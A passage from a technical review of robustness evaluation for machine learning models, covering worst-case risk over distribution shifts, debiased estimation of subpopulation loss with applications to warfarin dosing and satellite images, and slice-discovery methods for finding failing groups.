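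and c depends on k and the radius. This is the CVaR formula with a power added. Only losses above the cut-off η count, and the largest count most. When k is infinite, κ is 1 and the score is CVaR itself. A ball of this kind therefore describes a shift in the population and, equally, a way of averaging the worst losses.

The equivalence extends to all coherent risk measures. In finance, a coherent risk measure turns an uncertain loss into a single number and meets four conditions: higher losses never give a lower number, adding a constant to the loss adds the same constant to the number, doubling the loss doubles the number, and mixing two losses gives no more than the same mix of their numbers. Every worst-case expected loss meets these conditions. Li and colleagues explain that the converse also holds under mild technical conditions, so anyone who adopts a coherent risk measure implicitly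 chooses a family of distributions.

An f-divergence ball contains only reweightings of P. A kind of case that has no probability under P has none under any member of the ball. A Wasserstein ball does not have this restriction. It measures the cheapest way to turn P into Q by moving cases, when moving a case from z to z′ costs c(z, z′):

W_p(Q, P) = inf over γ of (∫ c(z, z′)^p dγ)^(1/p)

where γ ranges over all plans that pair up the cases of P with those of Q. Cases can move to places where P has none, for example to slightly blurred versions of the photographs in the test set.

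Wasserstein balls can also leave out relevant shifts. Evaluators often define the ball so that labels cannot change, which keeps the proportions of the labels fixed and so rules out a change in how common a disease is. If a rare group looks very different from the rest, making it common means moving many cases a long way, which a small ball does not allow. The cost function also has to reflect meaningful similarity. Jo and colleagues measure distance between features in a network's next-to-last layer, because distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of whether two images show similar things.

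The radius is hard to choose for both kinds of ball, because few people could say whether next year's patients will be within a KL divergence of 0.3 of this year's. Duchi and Namkoong call the choice of f and radius an important open question. They suggest splitting the data into parts that differ, for instance by label, and using the variation between the parts as a guide to future shifts.

### When the worst case adds nothing to the average

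For classifiers, a broad family can produce a worst-case score that adds no information beyond the average error rate. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved this for 0-1 loss and f-divergence balls. Each case has a loss of 0 or 1, so the risk under any distribution Q in the ball is the total weight Q gives to the model's errors. Giving every error the average weight of the errors, and doing the same for the correct cases, leaves the risk unchanged and, because f is convex, can't increase the divergence. Finding the worst case therefore requires choosing only two weights, one for errors and one for correct cases, and the pair that maximizes the risk depends only on the average error rate ε, the function f and the radius.

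Worst-case risk is therefore a function of ε that rises until it reaches 1 and then stays there. Below that point, the model with the lower average error always has the lower worst-case error. Hu and colleagues point out that, as a result, a developer who uses this score to decide how strongly to regularise a model will pick the setting with the lowest average error.

CVaR behaves in the same way when Z = (X, Y). As Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) show in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, the worst α fraction of cases consists of errors for as long as there are errors left to include, so the score is

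min(1, ε/α)

This is also the highest error rate that a group with share α could have, given an average error of ε. The score is therefore a limit implied by the average, and it doesn't show whether any real group's error rate is close to that limit.

The worst-case comparison of models A and B depends heavily on the family of distributions considered. A has an average error rate of 4.9% and B has one of 6.3%, but A makes most of its extra errors in the rarest group.

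| Family | A's worst error rate | B's worst error rate | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 4.9% | 6.3% | A |
| Subpopulations of 10% or more, Z = (X, Y) | 49.0% | 62.7% | A |
| Pearson ball, δ = 1, any reweighting | 26.5% | 30.5% | A |
| Subpopulations of 10% or more, Z = group | 13.0% | 8.7% | B |
| Pearson ball, δ = 1, equal weights within groups | 8.8% | 7.3% | B |
| Any mixture of the three groups | 40.0% | 15.0% | B |

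B beats A only when every distribution in the family reweights all the cases in a group by the same factor. The two Pearson rows use the same divergence and radius but different standard deviations. The first uses the standard deviation of the 0-1 loss, √(ε(1 − ε)), which depends only on ε. The second uses the standard deviation of the group error rates, which vary much more for A than for B. The evaluator supplied this new information by choosing the groups.

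Hu and colleagues recommend letting the user group the data by label, by subcategory, or by time and place of collection, and then allowing only the shares of the groups to change. In one test, they grouped a small dataset called blood by label. The model with standard training had an average error of 22.4%, against 33.4% for a model trained for the worst mix of labels. On the worst mix within their chosen radius, the standard model's error was 62.3% and the other model's was 36.7%.

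The result need not hold for a continuous loss, such as the squared error in the warfarin example. Two models can then have the same average loss but different tails, so their worst cases over individual patients can still differ. The result also need not hold for models that choose their answers at random. Zhai and colleagues imagine five classifiers, each 90% accurate, with at most one wrong on any case. A system that picks one of them at random for each case is still 90% accurate, but no case has more than a 20% chance of an error. At α = 0.1 its CVaR is 20%, compared with 100% for a single 90% accurate classifier. The number of errors stays the same, so this is an improvement only for users who care how the chance of an error is spread across cases.

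Guaranteeing a low worst-case error takes more data than guaranteeing a low average error, even when the two scores rank classifiers identically. In the Pearson ball with δ = 1, an average error of 0.1% becomes a worst-case error of 3.3%, and 0.2% becomes 4.7%, so a small mistake about the average becomes a large one about the worst case. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, calculated how much training data each guarantee needs. If some available classifier makes no errors, the number of cases needed to guarantee an average error below ε grows in proportion to 1/ε. For a worst-case error below ε in a Pearson ball of fixed radius, the number grows in proportion to 1/ε².

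The result does not hold for Wasserstein balls, because the worst-case error then also depends on how close a model's correct cases are to inputs it would get wrong. Suppose two classifiers both have an error rate of 5%, and the ball lets cases move by an average distance of 0.02. If every correct case of the first classifier is 0.1 away from an input it would get wrong, a fifth of all cases can go from correct to wrong, and the worst-case error is 25%. If the distance is 0.4 for the second classifier, only a twentieth can, and its worst-case error is 10%.

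### Hospitals, years and other environments

An evaluator with data from several hospitals or years can use these environments as the family of distributions. For a language model, the environments might be rewordings of the same prompt. If R_e is the model's risk in environment e, the simplest score is the maximum of R_e over the observed environments. Mathematically, this is the worst-group score with hospitals as the groups. This family's advantage over a ball is that every shift in it has really happened, including changes in equipment and record-keeping that no reweighting of a single hospital's data would produce. However, it requires data from many places. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) considers a third-party reviewer who receives a fixed model and one test set, and who can therefore only reweight the cases in that set.

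The purpose is usually to predict how the model will do in a hospital that nobody has tested. The maximum over tested hospitals is a poor guide to the worst hospital anywhere, since it tends to rise as the evaluator tests more of them. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) starts from the observation that no model can do well in every conceivable environment, and replaces the worst case with a probability. It treats environments as random draws and uses a quantile of their risks as the score:

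the smallest t such that R_e ≤ t with probability at least γ

Suppose a model's error rate is below 10% in 18 of 20 hospitals, 12% in another and 31% in the last. The maximum is 31%, and the observed 95% quantile is 12%. The quantile is less sensitive to a single outlier, but it doesn't reflect how bad the outlier is, and would stay at 12% even if the last hospital's error rate rose to 60%. CVaR over the hospitals would rise, because it averages the error rates in the tail.

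On the probabilistic reading, the maximum risk across 20 hospitals is a level that the next hospital has a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding, ignoring ties, if it is a random draw from the same source. That assumption is reasonable for hospitals in one country that buy the same product. It is much weaker for years, because next year is not a random draw from past years and a trend can expose the model to conditions unlike any on record.

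### The smallest shift that makes a model fail

All the scores so far require the evaluator to say how large a shift to expect. The evaluator can instead ask how large a shift would make the model unacceptable. For subpopulations, the answer is α*, the smallest subpopulation size at which the worst case is still within the limit. In the ten-strata example with a limit of 0.25, α* is 30%. A lower α* means that the model is acceptable for smaller subpopulations.

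Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, ask the question with KL divergence. They define a model's stability at a limit y as

I_y(P) = inf over Q of { D_KL(Q‖P) : E_Q[R] ≥ y }

where R can be the conditional risk given chosen attributes. The smallest failing shift multiplies the weight of each case by a factor proportional to exp(λR), with λ just large enough to bring the mean up to y. For the ten strata and y = 0.25, this gives λ ≈ 5.3 and a KL divergence of about 0.45. The hardest stratum grows from 10% of the population to 46%, the next hardest grows to 12%, and each of the others shrinks to between 4% and 8%.

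The worst 30% subpopulation also has a mean loss of 0.25, but its KL divergence from the population is 1.20 because it removes seven strata. The smallest failing shift therefore depends on how the evaluator measures size.

Namkoong and colleagues argue that a limit on loss is easier to set than a radius, since engineers know from experience how much error or cost they can tolerate. They compare the method with the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, which convinced people partly because a hidden factor would have had to be implausibly strong to explain the link. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) also considers such measures more intuitive. It describes a related measure, Gupta and Rothenhäusler's s-value, which is exp(−D_KL) for the smallest shift that brings an estimated parameter to zero. A value near 1 means a tiny shift is enough.

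A developer who asks the reverse question and learns that a model fails at a KL divergence of 0.45 still has to decide whether a shift of that size is likely. Looking at the shift itself helps, because it is easier to judge whether the hardest stratum might grow to 46% than whether a divergence of 0.45 is likely. The choice of attributes matters as much as before. If R is the 0-1 loss of individual cases, the smallest failing shift depends only on the average error, for the same reason as in Hu and colleagues' result.

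KL divergence also limits the search to reweightings of observed kinds of case. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, remove that limit by letting a shift both reweight cases and alter them. Two parameters set the penalties for reweighting and altering, and an infinite penalty rules out that kind of change. They compared small neural networks on predicting income, health insurance and deaths from COVID-19. Networks trained on deliberately altered inputs were the most stable when the penalty for altering cases was low, while those trained to give more weight to high losses were the most stable when the penalty for reweighting was low. Neither was more stable in general, so a developer who reported only one setting of the penalties could have chosen it to favor either method.

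The same method can test one input column at a time. For models predicting income in California, the column that marks a person as American Indian was among those that needed the least change to make the models fail. Blanchet and colleagues then checked accuracy by race and found that the neural network was about 72% accurate for the racial group it predicted least accurately, ten points below its overall accuracy.

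### Broad and narrow families

Researchers disagree about how broad the family of distributions should be. Sagawa and colleagues object that a broad divergence ball leads to models optimized for implausible distributions, and Hu and colleagues attribute this to the ball allowing every case to be weighted separately. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, show that restricting the shift to one variable does not always help. In their example, a model diagnoses a disease partly from whether a doctor has ordered a laboratory test, and the evaluator worries that testing policy will change. They take the worst 20% subpopulation among patients of the same age and disease status. Doctors in that subpopulation test every healthy patient and no sick ones, which no hospital would adopt as a policy.

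Thams and colleagues propose describing the change itself. They add a number to the log-odds that a doctor orders a test and limit its size. Adding 1, for instance, raises the testing rate from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%. The evaluator can allow different changes for sick and healthy patients and combine them with a change in the patients' ages. The worst case is then easy to describe to a doctor, who can say whether it might happen. But somebody must know in advance which mechanisms may change, and without a limit on the numbers, the worst case is again the absurd policy.

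The argument against narrow families of distributions is that they miss some shifts. Jo and colleagues found failures inside listed groups, and Blanchet and colleagues cite work in which models that withstood reweighting were still vulnerable to corrupted inputs. Duchi and colleagues reject the worst case over (X, Y) as too conservative, but warn that holding the distribution of outcomes given X fixed may be too optimistic, and they extend their method to allow for hidden factors. Li and colleagues also say their measure may be overly conservative when some values of Z are naturally close together, because it lets the weight of each value change independently.

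Much of the disagreement comes from using the scores for different purposes. A broad family suits an evaluator who wants a guarantee, because a model that passes also passes for every narrower family within it, even if some of the distributions could never occur. A failure is much less informative, because the worst distribution may be one of the impossible ones. An evaluator who reports a failure should therefore describe the distribution that produced it, as Thams and colleagues do with the testing policy. Ranking models requires even more care, because an implausible distribution can decide the winner. In the table above, model A scores better on the worst 10% of cases under Z = (X, Y), but each model is scored on a different set of cases, made up of the ones it gets wrong and enough correct ones to reach 10%.

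## How is the worst case estimated over subpopulations nobody has listed?

When a test set comes with a list of groups, an evaluator scores each group by averaging its losses. Without a list, the worst case over subpopulations of size α is the mean of the conditional risk μ(Z) over the α fraction of the population where it is highest. The evaluator doesn't observe μ(Z), only one loss per case. If Z includes a patient's age, weight and blood pressure, probably no two patients in the test set share the same values, so the evaluator can't estimate μ(Z) by averaging the losses of patients with identical Z.

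Individual losses are a poor substitute because the highest ones may be due to chance, as in the earlier example of a disease that nobody could predict. The evaluator has to separate cases that went wrong by chance from kinds of case that often go wrong.

### The procedure

Li and colleagues estimate the worst case with a second model, which predicts the first model's loss from Z. The evaluator takes n test cases not used in training, computes the loss on each and splits the cases into K folds. One fold is used for scoring and the others for fitting.

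1. On the fitting folds, train a regression μ̂ to predict the loss from Z by minimising squared error. Any machine learning method will do. Li and colleagues used gradient-boosted decision trees.
2. Find the cut-off q̂, the predicted loss that a fraction α of cases exceed. This step needs only values of Z, so cases without labels can help.
3. On the scoring fold, average the predicted losses over the α fraction of cases with the highest predictions.
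4. Flag the cases in the scoring fold whose predictions reach q̂. Add up their observed losses minus their predicted losses, divide by α times the size of the fold, and add the result to the average from step 3.
5. Repeat with each fold as the scoring fold and average the K results.

For a scoring fold of m cases, steps 3 and 4 give

min over η of { η + (1/αm) Σ (μ̂(z_i) − η)₊ } + (1/αm) Σ 1[μ̂(z_i) ≥ q̂] · (ℓ_i − μ̂(z_i))

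The first part is the CVaR formula applied to the predicted losses. The second part corrects for the regression's errors.

### Why the uncorrected estimate is biased

Without the correction, any error in the predicted losses for the tail becomes an error in the score. In the earlier example of ten equal strata, the mean loss is 0.10 and the two hardest strata have losses of 0.20 and 0.45, so the worst 20% has a mean loss of 0.325. Most regression methods pull their predictions towards the overall mean to avoid fitting noise. If the predictions move halfway to the mean, they are 0.15 and 0.275 for the two hardest strata, and the uncorrected score is 0.2125. On new cases from those strata, the observed losses exceed the predictions by 0.1125 on average, and adding this gives 0.325 again. A regression that overfits picks out kinds of case that happened to have high losses in the fitting folds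 and predicts too high a loss for them, so the correction is negative.

The correction fixes the level of the predictions but not their order. If the cut-off flags exactly a fraction α of the cases, the predictions in the two parts of the formula cancel, leaving the mean observed loss of the flagged cases. Suppose the regression wrongly ranks the stratum with a loss of 0.10 above the one with 0.20. The score is then the mean of 0.10 and 0.45, which is 0.275. Apart from sampling noise, the corrected score cannot exceed the true worst case. It underestimates the worst case when the regression flags the wrong cases, and in a safety test an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate.

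Wrong rankings add little error to the corrected score once the regression is nearly right. If every prediction is within 0.01 of the truth, two cases can swap places only if their true risks differ by less than 0.02. Better predictions therefore reduce both the number of swaps and the error each one adds. As a result, the error in the corrected score shrinks roughly with the square of the regression's error, while the error in the uncorrected score shrinks only in proportion to it. This difference matters because the error of a flexible regression usually falls more slowly than 1/√n, the rate for a simple average.

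The first version of the method, which Li and colleagues published in 2021, had no correction. They drew the same conclusions from it about the two applications described below.

### Confidence intervals and small subpopulations

The 95% confidence interval is the corrected score plus or minus 1.96·σ̂/√n, where σ̂ comes from the same folds. Its coverage approaches 95% as n grows if three conditions hold. The losses must have finite variance. The regression's largest error over Z and the error in the cut-off must both shrink faster than n^(−1/3). The conditional risk must vary smoothly around the cut-off, with no block of cases tied there.

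Ties are common when Z consists only of categories, such as sex and region. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, by Adarsh Subbaswamy, Roy Adams and Suchi Saria, breaks them by adding a little random noise to the predictions, which changes the worst-case risk by no more than the size of the noise. The condition on the largest error is harder to meet, and an evaluator can't verify it from the data. The regression has the least data for rare values of Z, where the losses may be highest.

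Li and colleagues also prove bounds that hold for any n, but these are too loose to serve as intervals. The bound for complex regressions includes the term

(2/α) · C · B · (2K·log(2/δ)/n)^(1/4)

where B is the largest possible loss, C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified, and the bound holds with probability 1 − 3δ. With 10,000 cases, two folds, α = 5% and 95% confidence, this term alone is about 8.4·C·B. Unless C is well below 1, the bound exceeds the largest loss the model could have.

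The error grows as α shrinks because fewer cases carry information about the tail. A test set of 10,000 has 500 cases in the worst 5% and 100 in the worst 1%. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), a paper about AI agents, proves that no method can avoid this. For losses between 0 and 1, any estimate of CVaR from n cases can have an error of order 1/√(αn), so in the worst case it needs about 1/α times as many cases as an estimate of the mean. The proof uses pairs of models that are hard to tell apart. With α = 5%, for example, a classifier with an error rate of 2.5% has a CVaR of 50% over individual cases, and one with an error rate of 2.7% has 54%. In 10,000 cases they would make about 250 and 270 errors, a difference only slightly larger than the standard deviation of each count, which is about 16.

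This limit applies even when the evaluator observes the relevant losses directly. Having to estimate μ(Z) adds a further problem. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria warn that a regularised regression may smooth over rare regions with high losses, which would make the estimate too low at small α unless the dataset is very large.

### The smallest acceptable subpopulation as a certificate

Li and colleagues' certificate of robustness, α*, is the smallest subpopulation size at which the worst-case loss stays within the acceptable limit. The worst-case loss never increases as the size α grows, so a computer can find α* by repeatedly halving the range of sizes.

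Their estimate of α* uses the uncorrected worst-case score, so it can be badly wrong. In the ten-strata example with a limit of 0.25, the true α* is 30%, but the regression that pulls its predictions halfway to the mean would give an estimate of 12.5%. The evaluator would then certify the model for subpopulations of that size, even though the worst subpopulation of that size has a mean loss of 0.40.

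Li and colleagues prove that either α* lies below a floor chosen in advance or the estimate's relative error is at most

U / (mean of (μ̂(Z) − cut-off)₊)

where U measures how accurately the evaluator can estimate the worst case. The denominator shrinks with α, so the bound gives little assurance about very small subpopulations, and they conjecture that this difficulty is unavoidable. A cautious evaluator could instead find the size at which the upper confidence limit of the corrected score crosses the limit.

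### The dispute over the cut-off

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria developed their estimator at about the same time, for a more general problem. Their estimator lets the evaluator hold the distribution of some variables fixed, for instance to change how doctors order tests without changing who the patients are. The cut-off then depends on the fixed variables. If the evaluator fixes nothing, the two estimators differ only in how they set the cut-off. Li and colleagues choose η by minimising over the scoring fold, whereas Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria use the cut-off they fitted on the other folds.

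Li and colleagues argue that the rival estimator does not appear to be debiased. The fitted cut-off has an error too, they say, and the estimator lacks a correction for it. They also call the proof of Neyman orthogonality incorrect. (An estimator has this property if small errors in its fitted parts have no first-order effect on the result.)

However, the cut-off needs no separate correction, because the true cut-off is the η that minimises the CVaR formula, and a smooth function is flat at its minimum. Suppose the conditional risk is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and α is 0.2. The true cut-off is then 0.8, which gives a worst-case risk of 0.9. A cut-off of 0.78 gives 0.901 and one of 0.79 gives 0.90025, so halving the error in the cut-off quarters the error in the worst-case risk. The derivative that Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria calculate in their appendix is zero for the same reason.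 The proof's conclusion about orthogonality therefore holds, and the objection from Li and colleagues gives an evaluator no reason to avoid the estimator. They are right, though, that the proof is careless, since it cites a theorem about optimisation for an expression that contains no optimisation.

### A check at a second hospital

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria compared an estimated worst case with a real shift. They tested their model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, on 10,000 emergency patients from one hospital. They allowed the pattern of laboratory tests to change but held the patients' demographics and rate of sepsis fixed. Doctors there ordered the relevant test for 11% of patients, while doctors at a second hospital in the same network ordered it for 23%. Among subpopulations containing 39% of the first hospital's patients, the one with the worst estimated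 performance also had an ordering rate of 23%. The model's estimated accuracy on that subpopulation roughly matched its actual accuracy at the second hospital.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. A worst case is a lower bound on performance, and a real shift may not reach it. Sepsis was also more common at the second hospital (2.8% of patients, against 2.1%), a change that the analysis had ruled out. That change alone would take 0.7 percentage points off the accuracy of a model that never diagnosed sepsis.

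### Warfarin doses

Earlier research had found that a linear model predicted warfarin doses at least as well, on average, as more complicated models. Li and colleagues used the warfarin records to test whether its simplicity made it less accurate for some patients. They compared it with ridge regression (a regularised linear model), random forests and boosted trees.

The linear model did as well as the others at every subpopulation size down to 5%. This supports using it, because doctors can easily inspect a linear formula. But the worst 5% of patients had up to six times the average loss, so they account for up to 30% of the total squared error. The similarity between the models suggests that some patients' doses are hard to predict from these records by any method.

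The comparison could have missed moderate differences because five per cent of the 4,788 patients is only 239. The error bars show variation over 50 random runs on the same dataset, so they don't measure how much the results would change with a new sample of patients.

### Satellite images

The second application tests whether the worst-case score can be used to pick a model that will do well on future data. Four neural networks sort satellite images into 62 types of land use. Li and colleagues scored them on 11,483 validation images from 2002–2013, then tested them on 22,108 images from 2016–2018.

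Three of the networks, two DenseNets and a DPN-68, were pretrained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. One DenseNet was then trained with the standard method (ERM) and the other with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which penalises features whose relation to the label varies between settings. The fourth network, CLIP WiSE-FT, averages the weights of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, with those of a version of CLIP tuned on satellite images. Li and colleagues used 60% original and 40% tuned weights so that the network's accuracy would match that of the others.

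| | Accuracy, 2002–2013 | Loss, 2002–2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Loss, 2016–2018 | Accuracy, Africa, 2016–2018 | Loss, Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. The DenseNet with IRM had the lowest average loss on the older images but the lowest accuracy on the later ones. CLIP WiSE-FT had the best worst-case score, and its lead grew as α shrank. This held whether Z contained all the information about place, time and cloud cover or only region and year, and adding the label to Z did not change it.

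CLIP's advantage on the later images is too large to be sampling noise. With 22,108 images, the standard error of an accuracy is about 0.3 points, and CLIP led by at least three points. It is less clear what this result means for the worst-case score.

Li and colleagues created the tie in average loss. CLIP WiSE-FT originally had an average loss of 1.6, against 2.4 to 2.8 for the other models, so it would have ranked first on average loss. They raised its loss to see whether it would still rank first on the worst-case score. To do this, they changed the temperature, a number that makes all of a network's probabilities more or less extreme without changing which class is most likely.

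This adjustment may have helped CLIP on the worst-case score. CLIP's losses look like those of a network with flattened probabilities, which is never very confident and so never has a large loss when it is wrong. Between the older images and the later African ones, CLIP's accuracy fell by 23 points but its loss rose by only 0.30, while the accuracy of the DenseNet with standard training fell by 28 points and its loss rose by 2.63. A model that ignored the image and gave all 62 classes the same probability would have a loss of ln 62, or 4.13, on every image, which is lower than the loss of any of the three ImageNet networks on Africa.

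Li and colleagues acknowledge that the DenseNet's overconfidence explains at least part of its poor score. They also found that their regression underestimated the DenseNet's highest losses, which suggests that the true gap was wider. But a developer could make the DenseNet's probabilities less extreme without changing any of its classifications. A comparison using 0-1 loss would remove the effect of overconfidence, and they leave that to future work.

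They ran two further comparisons, with other mixes of the CLIP weights:

| | Accuracy, 2002–2013 | Loss, 2002–2013 | Loss on worst 10% | Accuracy, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 24% tuned | 47% | 2.84 | 3.47 | 45% |
| ResNet-18 | 48% | 2.84 | 5.05 | 40% |
| CLIP, 27% tuned | 51% | 3.07 | 3.54 | 48% |
| VGG-11 | 51% | 3.06 | 6.07 | 45% |

Choosing by worst-case score gave the better model both times. However, in every success so far, CLIP beat a network pretrained on ImageNet, and other researchers had already reported that CLIP was robust on this dataset. Always choosing CLIP would have worked just as well. A harder test would compare many models of the same type and use a loss that doesn't depend on confidence.

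The shift also lies partly outside the family of distributions, because no reweighting of images from 2002–2013 can produce an image from 2017. Reweighting can change the mix of regions and land uses, and Li and colleagues found many more images of African housing in the later data. But the method gives no guarantee about changes in how buildings look.

### Later estimators and applications

In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to a larger medical dataset to test a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. The data covered 60,998 hospital stays and 91 characteristics, most of them other illnesses. The model's AUROC was 0.986 overall and 0.919 on the worst 5%. They set the lowest acceptable AUROC at 0.944, the score of a simpler model, and the worst subset fell below that when it contained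 about 10% of patients or fewer. They chose each subset by its expected loss, not its AUROC, so another 5% of patients could have an even lower AUROC.

Correcting for regression error also matters when testing whether a group's performance has dropped. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents tests for groups with a large decline in performance after a shift, and recommends corrected estimates because uncorrected ones don't give valid tests.

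An evaluator who has data on the patients a model will be used on may not need a worst-case estimate. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) estimate the risk in one specified target population, again correcting for errors in the fitted parts. Their method also allows for selective labels, which arise when earlier decisions determine whose outcomes anyone records. For example, a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. In tests on intensive care records, their estimates were closer to the true risk than those of methods that handled only the change in population or only the selective labels. The procedure of Li and colleagues assumes an observed loss for every test case, so its worst-case estimate could miss the patients with the worst predictions if most of the missing outcomes are theirs.

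## How are failing groups found when no attribute marks them?

The estimator of Li and colleagues gives the loss on the worst 5% of cases and flags the cases responsible, but it doesn't describe what they have in common, which a developer usually needs to know. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company whose vision system for cars misses stop signs in snow. Once the company knows that snow is the problem, it can collect more test drives in snowy regions or delay the launch there.

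Slice discovery is the task of finding a subset of the test cases (a slice) that is large enough to matter, has a high error rate and has a description that people can understand. Meeting only one or two of these conditions is easy. For example, the set of all the model's errors has an error rate of 100%, but its members may have nothing else in common. Relying on a radiologist to spot the pattern, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did with chest drains, is slow and can miss groups.

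### Searching combinations of recorded attributes

In a table, each row already has attributes, so a program can try combinations of them. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, built a tool called Slice Finder that does this. A slice is the set of rows that meet one or more conditions, such as "country is Germany and sex is male". The tool compares the mean loss in the slice, L_S, with the mean loss in all the other rows, L_rest, using an effect size:

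φ = √2 · (L_S − L_rest) / √(σ_S² + σ_rest²)

Here σ_S and σ_rest are the standard deviations of the losses. If they are equal, φ is the difference in mean loss measured in standard deviations.

1. Divide numeric columns into ranges, and calculate φ for every slice with a single condition.
2. Take the slices with φ above a threshold, such as 0.4, and test whether each difference is statistically significant, starting with the largest slice.
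3. Report the slices that pass.
4. Add one more condition to each of the remaining slices and repeat, until there are enough slices to report.

The search doesn't subdivide a slice it has already reported. This keeps the descriptions short, but the search can miss a subgroup with a higher error rate than the slice as a whole. In the Gender Shades data, a search that reported darker-skinned people as a problem for Face++ would never have reached darker-skinned women, whose error rate was twice that of darker-skinned people overall.

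Chung and colleagues tried the tool on a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns over $50,000. The top five slices were married people (14,065 of about 30,000), husbands (12,463), wives (1,406) and two groups of fewer than 100 people each with particular capital gains. Husbands and wives together number 13,869, so the first three slices are largely the same people. Chung and colleagues also planted failures by flipping labels at random in chosen slices. The search recovered these slices more accurately than a decision tree, which cannot return overlapping slices, and both did much better than clustering similar rows.

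The main objection to any such search is that it will find high error by chance. A table with 14 attributes of ten values each has 140 slices with one condition, 9,100 with two and 364,000 with three. If the model were equally good everywhere, a test at the 5% level would still flag about 455 of the slices with two conditions. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, but with thousands of tests it misses many real failures. Slice Finder uses α-investing, which starts with an allowance of error probability, uses some of it on each test and adds some back after each discovery. This limits the expected number of false discoveries to a chosen fraction of the expected number of all discoveries, and the user doesn't have to fix the number of tests in advance.

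However, the correction counts only the slices that reach the significance test, which are selected for their large effect size in the same data. For a credit card fraud model, Chung and colleagues list a slice with 29 of 984 transactions and an effect size of 0.41. If losses vary equally inside and outside the slice, a random set of 29 transactions would reach that effect size about 1.5% of the time. The data has 29 attributes, which form 406 pairs, so a search that tried only one slice per pair would find about six such slices by chance. Chung and colleagues did not test the slices they listed for significance. *AutoSlicer* (2022) uses a minimum slice size to shorten a similar search, which also removes many of the noisiest candidates.

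### Clustering images and naming the clusters

A photograph has no attribute columns to search, so *HiBug2* (2025) uses a model to tag each image and then searches combinations of tags. A more common approach is to cluster the images by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes so that similar images get similar lists. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) does this in three steps.

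1. Compute an embedding z for each image with CLIP, which can also embed phrases, so that an image lands near phrases that describe it.
2. Fit a mixture model, which assumes that each case comes from one of several clusters S_j, each with its own typical embedding, true label y and prediction ŷ. The fit maximises

 Σ_i log Σ_j P(S_j) · P(z_i | S_j) · [P(y_i | S_j) · P(ŷ_i | S_j)]^γ

A larger γ groups examples more by their kind of error and less by how they look. To name each cluster, the method averages its embeddings, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and picks the closest phrase from a list of thousands. Without the subtraction, a cluster of misclassified birds would tend to get the name "bird".

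Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset and a model, each with at least one known failing group. They created the failures by making a group rare in training, correlating the label with another feature, or giving the group wrong labels. Domino found the group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On everyday photographs, the phrase Domino ranked first as a description of the group was the group's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of failure. Domino missed nearly two thirds of the failing groups, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no failing group.

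Some earlier methods clustered the audited model's own internal activations. On everyday photographs, these activations scored almost 15 points lower than CLIP embeddings on the share of a cluster's top ten images that belong to the planted group. The gap was much smaller when the failure came from a spurious correlation, probably because a model that relies on the background has to represent it. For these failures, a naive method that sorted images only by true and predicted label did better than Domino. In the earlier example of cows and camels, every misclassified cow stands on sand, so the misclassified cows are already the failing group.

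The ranking of methods depends on which failures researchers plant. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) introduced SpotCheck, a benchmark of synthetic images, and found that a single planted failure is easier to find than several. Models in SpotCheck have to detect a square while features such as the background and the object's color vary, according to *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023). A method called PlaneSpot beat its rivals on SpotCheck. But on 886 public test cases from the Domino project, *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) usually ranks PlaneSpot last of four methods, behind Domino.

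Even an accurate name for a failing group may not explain why the model fails on it. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* that the names come from an outside model with no connection to how the audited model reached its answer. Their method clusters errors by the concepts the audited model used. It works only for concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then compute the output, such as a diagnosis, from them.

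Language models make it possible to start with a description of a group that might fail. In *LADDER* and similar methods, a language model proposes attributes that might explain a classifier's errors. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to list conditions that might cause trouble for an object detector, such as "bicycle at night", and derives more from captions of the test images. A vision-language model then rates how well each case fits each condition, and the method keeps a condition if errors become more common as the fit improves.

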